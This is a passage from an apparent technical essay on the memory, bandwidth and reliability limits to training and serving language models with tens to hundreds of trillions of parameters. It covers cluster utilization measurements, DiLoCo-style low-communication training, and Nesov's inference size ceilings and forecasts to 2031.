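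A reader of the 2025 essay objected that Dettmers had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which store a number and multiply by it in the same place. Memristors would avoid the von Neumann bottleneck, but nobody is known to have trained a large language model on them. Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates, according to a forum commenter's summary, that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and that the theoretical minimum energy for computing is about three million times lower than what chips use now. The factor of 200 is not far from Dettmers's original 100, which counted from 2020 rather than 2025, but neither figure measures how fast data can move.

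### Simulating 100 trillion parameters

Researchers have also used software models to test whether a cluster could train a model near Perez's size. In *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training* (2023), Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc started with memory. Training takes about 20 bytes per parameter in their setup, so one copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 200 terabytes, the memory of about 2,500 H100s. No known way of splitting one copy across that many chips would use even half of their computing capacity.

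Their program, Calculon, calculates how long a training step takes and how much memory it needs, given a description of the model, the cluster and the way the work is divided. Each calculation takes about a millisecond, so the group could search billions of combinations of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. They simulated 4,096 chips training models of 1 to 128 trillion parameters, varying the fast memory on each chip from 40 to 160 gigabytes and adding a second pool of slower memory of up to 2 terabytes per chip.

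The second pool works because a chip needs only a few layers at a time. While it computes one layer, it loads the next from slow memory and sends the previous one back. These transfers cause no delay if they finish before the layer's arithmetic does. Isaev and colleagues found that a connection of 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, about a thirtieth of the H100's main memory bandwidth, was fast enough. Veedrac's drives would be too slow, because 4,096 chips reading at that speed need 410 terabytes a second in total.

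With 80 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slow memory per chip, the simulated cluster trained models of up to 11 trillion parameters at more than 75% utilization. For 128 trillion parameters, it needed 120 gigabytes of fast memory and either 1 or 2 terabytes of slow memory, as the group's summaries differ on the slow memory figure. The B200, released the following year, has enough fast memory for the larger model.

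At 75% of their peak 16-bit speed, 4,096 H100s do about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, training a dense model of 128 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 20,000 years, and training it on only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take more than two years. The high utilization shows that memory need not stop developers from training such a model, but it does not show whether they could add enough chips to finish in a reasonable time.

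Isaev and colleagues looked at a smaller model, with 1 trillion parameters. As they added chips without enlarging the model, the speedup stalled at around 12,288 chips. Each chip's matrices had become so small that it multiplied them inefficiently and had too little arithmetic to do while it waited for data. More copies of the model would have helped, but the batch size limits their number. With larger models, the speedup stalls at a higher chip count because each chip has more to do. The group concluded that going past 10 trillion parameters and 10,000 chips would take larger scale-up systems, which Nvidia has since built.

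The stall is not a general limit on cluster size. Grok 3 reportedly used 100,000 H100s, eight times as many. A larger batch, a larger model or better overlap between communication and arithmetic would move the point at which adding chips stops helping.

### A 100-billion-dollar data centre

Gherghescu and colleagues started with a budget. In 2024 the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre. Spending 70% of that on B200 racks would buy about 1.67 million chips. The group found no single place in the United States that could power them all, so they divided the data centre between the east and west coasts.

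Using the 2022 scaling law, they calculated that the data centre could train a model with 52.5 trillion parameters in six months on 1,650 trillion tokens, or one with 103.5 trillion parameters in two years on 3,226 trillion tokens. Both figures assume that every chip runs at its full rated 4-bit speed. That rating counts work the chip can skip when half the numbers are zero, a condition ordinary training does not meet.

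Excluding the skipped work halves the speed, using 16-bit arithmetic cuts the remainder to a quarter, and a utilization of 50% halves it again. The data centre would then do a sixteenth of the arithmetic. Under the scaling law, compute grows with the square of model size, so it could train a model a quarter as large, with about 13 trillion parameters in six months or 26 trillion in two years. The 103.5-trillion-parameter model would take 32 years. Gherghescu and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to train in 4-bit arithmetic have had mixed results.

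Shorter numbers also explain why they needed no second memory pool. They allowed about 4 bytes per parameter, while Isaev and colleagues allowed 20. At about 4 bytes, the 100-trillion-parameter model just fits in the fast memory of 2,240 chips, ten for each of its 224 layers. At 20 bytes, one copy of the model would need more than 10,000 chips or a pool of slower memory.

The cluster would train 721 copies of the model at once. Each rack holds the same layer from seven copies, so the chips can add up many of the gradients over the fast links before using the slower network. The group calculated that a layer takes 145 milliseconds for the forward pass and 290 for the backward pass, and that nearly all communication can happen during that time. If the network performs perfectly, communication would add only about 5 milliseconds per step.

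To check that condition, they simulated the transfers between pipeline stages on a network of 1,024 machines. A perfect network would need 3 milliseconds. With the standard protocol, which sends each transfer along a single path, some transfers collided and the last one arrived after 15 milliseconds. The group estimated that this delay took up about 3% of training time. Protocols that spread each transfer over many paths came within 5% of the ideal. The simple formula was therefore off by a factor of five under the standard protocol, though this had a small effect on the whole run. The simulation covered less than a thousandth of the planned chips, and a formula or simulation that leaves out failed chips and software faults cannot show how often a real cluster of that size would stop.

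The study also assumes its batch size, and this assumption matters more. Each copy is a pipeline of 224 stages and needs about two passages per stage to keep them all busy. With 32,000 tokens per passage and 721 copies, each training step would process more than 10 billion tokens. For a run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the batch-size laws in the previous section give useful batches of 60 million to 2.4 billion tokens. Even at 2.4 billion, each copy would get only about 100 passages, and in an ordinary pipeline its chips would be idle more than two thirds of the time.

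Shorter passages would fill the pipeline better. At 4,000 tokens each, the idle share would fall to about a fifth, but only if the batch-size law that allows the largest batches holds at a scale where nobody has tested it. Simulations can find the arrangement that keeps chips busiest for a given batch size, but researchers have to train models to find out how large the batch can be before extra text stops helping.

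## Measurements on working clusters, and training with less communication

A simulation gives the utilization that a cluster should reach. To find out what a real cluster reaches, engineers count the tokens it processes each second, multiply by the FLOP that each token needs and divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the FLOP per token at

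6 × P + 12 × L × d × s

where P is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers, d the length of a token's list of numbers and s the number of tokens in a passage. The second term covers attention. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens, it adds less than 3%. With passages of 32,000 tokens it would add more than 40%, so utilization figures from groups that count differently are only roughly comparable.

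### Utilization on clusters of up to 12,000 chips

*MegaScale*, ByteDance's 2024 report, measures the effect of cluster size by keeping the model at 175 billion parameters and the batch at 12.6 million tokens, and changing only the number of chips. Going from 3,072 chips to 12,288 made training 3.7 times as fast, rather than four times. On the larger cluster, a run over GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days. Nvidia's Megatron-LM software lost more efficiency on the same job, falling from 48.7% of the chips' peak speed to 41.2%.

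With a fixed batch, some loss of utilization is expected as the cluster grows. When the engineers let the batch grow with the cluster, with a 530-billion-parameter model, utilization hardly changed. This is an easier test than a real run, which gains little from tokens beyond the critical batch size.

Newer reports mostly concern mixture-of-experts models and give lower utilization figures. In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), utilization for a model with 352 billion parameters fell from 32.5% to 27.9% as engineers added chips at a fixed batch size. They attribute the fall to idle time in the pipelines, which had fewer microbatches to process. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports training steps on 12,288 chips for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active.

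Dense models can also run well below half of peak. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on a Swiss supercomputer. With 4,096 chips, each chip did about 80% as much work as on a small cluster. The reported speed of 723 tokens a second per chip is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or 30% of the peak of an H100-class chip. The engineers concluded that such runs depend less on peak arithmetic than on communication and on how well the software coordinates thousands of chips.

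| Year | Model | Chips | Utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 trillion parameters, dense | 3,072 A100s | 52% | Narayanan and colleagues |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion, dense | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| 2024 | 175 billion, dense | 3,072 A100s | 59% | *MegaScale* |
| 2024 | 175 billion, dense | 12,288 A100s | 55% | *MegaScale* |
| 2026 | 70 billion, dense | Up to 4,096 | About 30% (calculated) | *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* |
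| 2026 | 1.04 trillion, 35 billion active | 12,288 | 35% | Zhai and colleagues |

The type of model seems to matter more than the size of the cluster. Zhai and colleagues measured an average of 32.9% across clusters of 128 to 12,288 chips and saw no decline on the largest ones. But they ran larger models on the larger clusters, which kept every chip supplied with work.

Their work explains one reason sparse models run slowly. Each chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, and in a mixture-of-experts model the router decides how many tokens land on each chip. In 97% of steps, the most heavily loaded experts got less than 1.2 times the average number of tokens, but in the rest they got up to 2.6 times the average. On 512 chips, a run with enough spare memory for these spikes reached 24.6% utilization. A run without it reached 30.0% in normal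 steps but crashed on the spikes, and each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. The group's software avoids this choice by responding to spikes during the run. It moves some results to slower memory, stores them in fewer bits, or discards them and recomputes them later.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek saved resources by training the model partly in 8-bit arithmetic and connecting its chips through several parallel networks, each only two layers of switches deep. A shallow network costs less and sends each message through fewer switches.

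### Clusters of 100,000 chips

Public measurements of utilization are scarce above 12,000 chips, but Meta has described how communication behaves on the cluster it used for Llama 4. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs several buildings. A message takes 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of the same building, and 30 times as long between buildings. At full speed, the chips could send 2.8 times as much data as the links between zones and buildings can carry, down from 7 times in Meta's network for Llama 3.

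The developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links and send gradients over the slow ones in the background. Meta's new communication software shortened training steps by up to 12%, so in the worst case communication had been taking up at least 12% of the step time.

Failures become a bigger problem as clusters grow. *MegaScale* reports on a production run of several weeks, on more than 10,000 chips, that restarted over 100 times. Engineers' tools found faults in under 10 minutes on average, and the run got back to where it had been within another 15. It spent over 90% of its time on useful steps. If "several weeks" means four, a failure came every 6.7 hours and lost the run up to 25 minutes, or about 6% of the time. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, a failure would come every 40 minutes, and the same recovery would take up roughly 40% to 60% of the time. Large clusters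 need much faster recovery, and Si and colleagues' software starts a run on 96,000 chips up to 11 times faster than before.

Less severe faults also slow training. Some of ByteDance's servers were 10% slower than the rest for no visible reason, and since every chip waits for the slowest, removing them raised utilization by 0.7%. In other runs, utilization drifted down over time until the engineers traced the decline to housekeeping code that paused different chips at different moments.

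### The 174-trillion-parameter demonstration

The largest parameter counts still come from BaGuaLu, the system for China's Sunway supercomputer. Ma, He and Qiu (2022) report in *BAGUALU* that its training steps on a 14.5-trillion-parameter model ran at more than 10^18 operations a second on over 37 million processor cores. They report that the system could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compare to the number of synapses in a human brain.

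The group seems to have trained neither model to a useful level. A machine running at 10^18 operations a second would take less than four days to repeat GPT-3's training. According to the scaling laws, a 175-trillion-parameter model with a sparsity factor of 30 would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 1,600 years on the same machine. Training that model on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about four months but would leave almost all of its parameters nearly untrained.

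BaGuaLu-2, the 2026 system, also comes from Tsinghua University. It sustains twice the speed with a model one-fourteenth the size, as its designers no longer aimed for a record number of parameters.

### Training across separate sites

A developer who runs out of chips or power at one site can add a second site, but the links between distant sites are far slower than those inside a data centre. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method for this, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes its setting as "islands" of poorly connected clusters. One round of training goes as follows:

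1. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains its own copy of the model on its own text for H steps with an ordinary optimizer. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
3. The sites average these differences.
4. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site continues from the result.

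With M sites, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ at the start − θ at site m)

where θ stands for the parameters. Suppose two sites start with a parameter at 10, and training takes it to 9.0 at one site and 9.4 at the other. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.8, and plain averaging would set the parameter to 9.2. The second optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, known as momentum, so a parameter that has been falling for a while ends up somewhat below 9.2. The DeepMind group found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

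DiLoCo divides the total traffic between sites by H, but it still sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) cuts the parameters into fragments and sends each at a different step, while training continues. For a model of GPT-3's size, with two bytes per parameter and 20-second steps, ordinary data parallelism would require each site to send 350 gigabytes per step, or 140 gigabits a second. With 24 fragments and one fragment sent per step, each site would send 14.6 gigabytes per step, or about 6 gigabits a second.

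Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others keep training and it rejoins later.

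To test this, the researchers trained models using on the order of a thousand real chips and simulated failures for up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year. The table compares ordinary training, which could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, with training on eight decoupled groups of chips. The scores are averages for a dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens.

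| | Ordinary training | Eight decoupled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Useful time, 150,000 simulated chips | 88% | 98% |
| Useful time, 1.2 million simulated chips | 58% | 88% |
| Useful time, 2.4 million simulated chips | 40% | 80% |
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Text score, 1.2 million simulated chips | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Image score, 1.2 million simulated chips | 59.4 | 58.6 |

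The scores are equal within the noise, and the decoupled run needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The group found similar results for dense models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and for small mixture-of-experts models. The simulated failure rate, one per chip per year, is deliberately high. At that rate, ByteDance's 10,000 chips would have failed 27 times a day, but its run restarted only about four times a day. The figures for 150,000 simulated chips may therefore be closer to what a real cluster of a million would see, and ordinary training still spent 88% of its time training at that simulated size.

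Letting sites drift apart lowers scores if the central program doesn't wait long enough for their updates. In a test on two kinds of TPU, the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18% before the researchers added further variation. Waiting for all eight groups gave a text score of 54.4 and an image score of 37.6 but wasted 16% of the time. Accepting updates from a single group at a time wasted no time but lowered the scores to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the short pause for late groups raised them to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no wasted time.

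Other successors change how the copies exchange updates. SparseLoCo sends only part of each update. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with partial mixing that keeps the copies close together. It reports much better use of the chips and training progress comparable to DiLoCo's, in some cases nearly identical, though looser mixing can make training less stable. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) schedules exchanges to avoid clashes with models that are serving users on the same hardware.

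So far these methods have had only small tests. The 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The largest model that Douillard and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, but it processed only 141 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, using an estimated 7,000 times the compute of the 5-billion-parameter run, but has published little about how it synchronized them.

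### How the measurements compare with the calculated limits

No known training run comes close to the 2 × 10^28 FLOP at which H100s should begin to lose efficiency. The largest estimates for finished models, including the informal guess for 2026, are around 10^27. The clusters with published utilization are much further from the limit. At the speed Zhai and colleagues measured, a cluster would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months and take over 300 years to reach the limit.

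By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the model and batch in ByteDance's test could run on roughly 270,000 A100s before limited bandwidth slowed each chip to less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. In the test, utilization on 12,288 chips was already down to 85% of its level on 256, although the smaller run used a smaller batch. If utilization kept falling at the rate measured between 3,072 and 12,288 chips, it would cross the 80% threshold at about 38,000 chips, a seventh of the formula's number.

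The calculated limit grows with the square of the number of chips that can work efficiently on a given model, so a sevenfold error in that number would lower the A100's limit about 50-fold, from 3 × 10^28 FLOP to around 6 × 10^26, close to the estimate for Grok 4. This extrapolates from four cluster sizes, one model and the software of 2023, so it is weak evidence for any particular number. It is consistent with the margin of error that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gave for their simple estimates, and suggests that those estimates are too high.

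Real networks also fall short of their ratings. *Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Hanindhito, Patel and John) reports measurements on two ordinary servers with four A100s each. Data moving directly between chips in different servers reached at most 52% of the rated speed, apparently because of congestion inside the servers' main processors. Small messages took up to 6 microseconds, or up to 40 when they had to cross between processors, while the latency calculation assumes 1. Training with the model split between the two servers ran at a fifth of the speed of plain data parallelism. Purpose-built clusters do much better, but the calculated bandwidth limit is very sensitive to such shortfalls.

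DiLoCo and its successors do little to raise these limits, because they reduce only the gradient traffic between copies of the model. In the earlier GPT-3 example, this traffic was at most a twentieth of the traffic from tensor parallelism, which DiLoCo does not reduce. DiLoCo is mainly useful for joining distant sites and containing failures.

Training with less communication could help more if it allowed a run to use more text at once than the critical batch size permits, since a developer could then add copies of the model instead of cutting each matrix into smaller tiles. In one relevant test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a fixed 128 billion tokens and raised the number of groups from 4 to 16 for part of the run. The text score stayed at about 60.6. But ordinary training with a batch enlarged to match did just as well, at 60.4, so at that scale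 neither method had reached the point where extra text per step stops helping.

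## Memory limits on running very large models

Running a trained model for users, called inference, takes far less memory per parameter than training because it needs no gradients or optimizer values. But the model generates an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and every token takes a full pass through the layers. On each pass the chips have to read the parameters, also called weights, from main memory. A model can therefore be small enough to train and store but too slow to use.

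### One user and a hundred

Ege Erdil's *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023) gives the example of a dense model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters, which exactly fills the memory of 20 H100s. Each chip holds a twentieth of every layer. One token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can do in 0.05 milliseconds at 3 × 10^15 operations a second each. But reading the 1.6 terabytes of weights at a combined 60 terabytes a second takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips spend about 0.2% of the time computing, and the user gets at most 37 tokens a second.

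Erdil's figure for arithmetic speed is a little high. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a chip-research firm, lists the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit numbers. Using this figure raises the share of time the chips are busy to 0.3% but doesn't change the speed for the user, because memory is the limit either way.

Serving many people together keeps the chips busier, because they can use each weight for everyone's next token before loading more. With 100 users, the chips in Erdil's example are busy about 20% of the time, although he expects a real service to do much worse because of overheads he left out. If good utilization takes 1,000 simultaneous users and each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, the provider needs at least 144,000 customers. Allowing for quiet hours, Erdil thinks the number may be closer to a million.

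When a sparse model serves a single user, the chips need to read only the experts that the router picks. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a single server of eight B200s. Reading all the model's weights in 8-bit form would take that server about 12 milliseconds, which would allow fewer than 90 passes a second. Reading only the 40 billion active parameters takes well under a millisecond. But this advantage mostly disappears as users are added. If each token uses one expert in 30, chosen at random, 100 tokens will need about 97% of the experts, so a provider that spreads the cost over many users has to read nearly the whole model on every pass.

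### The stored context

Each conversation also takes up memory. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Recomputing them for each new token would be very wasteful, so the chips store them in the KV cache. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each key and each value contains 12,288 numbers, so at two bytes per number the cache takes 4.7 megabytes per token. A full conversation of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 gigabytes. A server of eight H100s could hold GPT-3's weights and about 30 such conversations.

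At the same rate, a 262,000-token conversation would take 1.2 terabytes, more than three times as much as the weights. Newer models avoid this by sharing or compressing the keys and values, but the cache still takes up memory that the weights also need, and the chips must read a conversation's cache to write each new token. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain the chips' HBM enough that providers move parts of the cache to ordinary memory and solid-state drives.

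When a model processes a prompt, all the tokens are known in advance, so the chips can handle thousands at once and reuse each weight. Speed is then limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that uses such as chatbots and computer-operating agents now differ so much in their balance of arithmetic and memory use that data centres will need several kinds of hardware.

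Amazon's Trainium3 chip shows how the balance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth can affect profit. It has about 17% of the 4-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB300, about 60% of the memory bandwidth, and roughly 30% of the total cost of ownership. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a November 2026 estimate by SemiAnalysis that a provider selling GLM-5.3 at the published price would earn a margin of 73.5% on Trainium3 and 53% on GB300. The estimate covers one model, with different software on each chip, and Trainium3 is sometimes slower at processing prompts.

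The amount of memory matters too. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a GB300 rack served DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, up to 2.83 times as fast as a GB200 rack. Its performance per dollar was up to 2.31 times as high, although the specifications suggested at most 1.25 times. SemiAnalysis credits the GB300's larger memory, which allows a way of dividing the work that needs more memory than the GB200 rack has.

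### How large a model can be before it is too slow

Vladimir Nesov, who also estimated Mythos's training compute, used these constraints to calculate a maximum model size for 2026 in four steps.

1. Find how long a chip takes to read all of its HBM. On a GB200, each stack of memory chips holds 24 gigabytes and delivers 1 terabyte a second, so a full read takes 24 milliseconds. Every stack works in parallel, so this is also the time for the whole rack.
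2. Set a speed. Nesov requires 80 tokens a second for each user, or one every 12.5 milliseconds. He assumes a threefold gain from speculative decoding, in which a cheap predictor guesses several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds.
3. Find how many racks a provider can chain. A model too big for one rack can run as a pipeline, but a request has to go through the racks one after another.
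4. Add up the memory in the longest chain that is fast enough.

The third step needs some algebra. Let T be the time for a full read and N the number of racks, and suppose that weights fill half of the memory and caches the other half. Reading the weights takes T/2 in each rack, or N × T/2 along the chain. The requests are spread along the pipeline, so each rack reads only 1/N of its caches at a time. Over N racks, that adds up to another T/2. The condition is

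(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

With T at 24 milliseconds, two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so two is the limit. Nesov stores weights in 4-bit numbers, half a byte each. Weights get half the memory, so the chain can hold as many parameters as it has bytes. A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes, so two racks can serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

| System | Year widely available | Full read (milliseconds) | Memory per system (terabytes) | Systems in the chain | Ceiling (trillion parameters) |
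|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 20 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 2024 | 30 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 24 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 36 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 13 | 20 | 4 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 2028 | 12 to 13 | 110 | 4 | 442 |
| Feynman, eight Kyber racks linked | 2029 | 16 | 590 | 3 | 1,700 |
| Feynman, second year | 2030 | 14 | 740 | 4 | 2,900 |

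Kyber is a planned Nvidia rack with 576 processor dies, four times as many as the current design. Feynman is the generation after Rubin. Nesov dates each system a year after its release, to give companies time to install enough of them. The last two rows rest on his guesses about chips Nvidia has not yet built.

More memory can reduce the size of the largest model a system can serve. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so a full read takes longer and only one rack fits within the limit. The GB300 is still much better for models that fit comfortably. For the H100, using the 24 milliseconds implied by SemiAnalysis' specifications instead of Nesov's 20 still gives a chain of two.

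The low ceilings of 2023 and 2024 may explain why models grew so little in those years. Nesov estimates that the compute available to a leading developer in 2024 was best suited to a model with 4.2 trillion total parameters, over three times what the servers of the day could run at his target speed. GPT-4.5 was released in early 2025, before GB200 racks were common. If it had about 7 trillion parameters, as he thinks likely, it would have needed five ordinary B200 servers in a chain. Reading memory alone would then have taken 68 milliseconds per pass and limited the model to 44 tokens a second. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is about a third of the one Nesov used, which would imply a smaller and faster model.

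### Forecasts to 2031

The ceiling is the largest model size that a provider could run at that speed. To forecast the sizes that developers will choose, Nesov also estimated how much compute they will have for pretraining each year. He then calculated the number of active parameters that would make the best use of that compute and multiplied it by a sparsity factor.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters (trillions) | Sparsity factor | Total parameters (trillions) |
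|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 | 8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 | 30 | 240 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 | 30 | 650 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 26 | 30 | 790 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 | 30 | 1,400 |

Nesov's estimate for 2028, for example, assumes 2 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute and a sparsity factor of 30, for which he takes 240 training tokens per active parameter as the best ratio. The rule that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP then gives 3.7 trillion active parameters (N) and about 900 trillion tokens (D). He assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, 4.5 times too few. He divides the shortfall equally, on a logarithmic scale, between repeating the text and enlarging the model, so the developer goes over the text 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger. The model then has 7.9 trillion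 active parameters and 30 times as many in total, about 240 trillion.

These are one analyst's estimates. Most of the forecast jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters in two years, which surprised some readers, comes from storing more parameters that each token does not use. Training compute rises 15-fold and active parameters sixfold. Nesov guesses that the resulting model would improve on the largest of 2026 by about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 improves on its Claude Sonnet 4.5. He thinks the step from 2028 to 2031 would be smaller.

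The model's total size depends heavily on the sparsity factor. At a factor of 8 and the 120 tokens per active parameter that Nesov pairs with it, the same run in 2028 would produce a model of about 75 trillion total parameters. One reader questioned the ratios of text to parameters and recommended Farseer, under which larger runs need more text per parameter. Nesov replied that his ratio is already 12 times the one from 2022, and that he took it from experiments on sparse models rather than from either formula. He also argued that high sparsity is less useful when text is scarce. The reader became more open to lower sparsity in the largest models, which would give them fewer total parameters than forecast.

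A provider could avoid passing requests through a long chain of racks by spreading each layer's experts over several racks, as DeepSeek does with several servers. Nesov thinks this is possible but probably unattractive, since every layer would need two trips over the slow network between racks. The additional parameters would also add little quality if the number of active parameters stayed the same.

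According to Nesov, users pay mostly for active parameters and cache, so developers can raise the total parameter count toward the ceiling at little cost until it begins to slow the model down. This is plausible, but the largest open model is still well below the ceiling. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* covers a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, while the ceiling for GB300 racks is 20 trillion. Nesov suggests that Chinese developers sized their models for older servers and have too little compute to train more active parameters.

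His ceilings are also optimistic. They leave out any time for arithmetic or network traffic that cannot overlap with memory reads. Storing weights in 8-bit numbers, which very large models may need for accuracy, would halve every figure. The chains would also be shorter if speculative decoding gave a smaller gain than he assumes.

### Whether the hardware is on schedule

The ceiling for 2027 depends on Rubin racks, which already exist. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the latest round of MLPerf, an industry speed test for AI training, included a system of 16 Rubin racks. The same article lists 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, so the largest sites still run mainly on the generation with the 20-trillion ceiling.

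AMD's competing chip, the MI455X, has 432 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes a second, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. Nesov's method gives a time of 18.5 milliseconds to read all of the chip's memory and a chain of three racks. With 72 chips in each rack, the ceiling is about 93 trillion parameters, close to Rubin's.

The Kyber rack is much less certain. One reader of Nesov's forecast pointed to a report that Nvidia had delayed the rack again and would not ship it with Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia puts the same chips into racks of the current size, with 144 dies, each rack will have about 28 terabytes and a chain of four will hold 110 trillion parameters. Developers would then have to run the 240-trillion-parameter model forecast for 2028 at less than the target of 80 tokens a second, or wait for Feynman racks in about 2029.

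### Epoch AI's index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the modelled workload has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and support for short number formats, as well as on arithmetic.

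In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the inference capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supply about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the arithmetic.

Nesov's ceilings and the index both show an unusually large gain for this generation. Per chip, the GB300 scores 8 times as high as the H200 on the index, and the coming Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300. Nesov's ceilings rise 18-fold and then fourfold over the same steps, partly because he counts whole racks and partly because the two measure different things. The index would matter more to a provider with small models and many customers, but only the ceiling is relevant to whether a model of Perez's size is usable.

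Epoch AI also checked its index against a real model, Kimi K3, and the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Nesov's ceilings have not been tested this way, and an error of the same size would matter.

### When 175 trillion parameters becomes usable

At four bits each, 175 trillion parameters take up 87.5 terabytes. If half of the memory has to stay free for caches, storing them takes 13 GB200 racks. One pass through the model would take about 160 milliseconds, so each user would get at most 18 tokens a second, even with speculative decoding.

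Nine Rubin racks could hold the same model and complete a pass in about 62 milliseconds, which allows 48 tokens a second. That is below Nesov's target but above the minimum Epoch AI uses. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, its study of how many people the world's Nvidia racks can serve, assumes users would expect at least 35. If real racks reached only half the calculated speed, as in the Kimi K3 test, users would get 24 tokens a second.

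Two Kyber racks of Rubin Ultra chips would in theory reach about 160 tokens a second, so they would just meet the target of 80 at half that speed. On Nvidia's hardware, a provider could therefore serve a model this size slowly in 2027 and comfortably in 2028, or in 2029 if Kyber is delayed until the Feynman generation.

Google may already have the hardware to run such a model. Each of its TPU v7 pods connects 9,216 chips with fast links, and the model's 8-bit weights, plus an equal amount of memory for caches, would fill only a fifth of a pod's memory. A full read takes about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for 80 tokens a second. But each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, so traffic between experts on thousands of chips would pass through many other chips on the way. The calculation leaves out that delay, which could be large.

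By Nesov's rules, training a sparse model with 175 trillion parameters would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is between what he expects training runs to use in 2027 and 2028.

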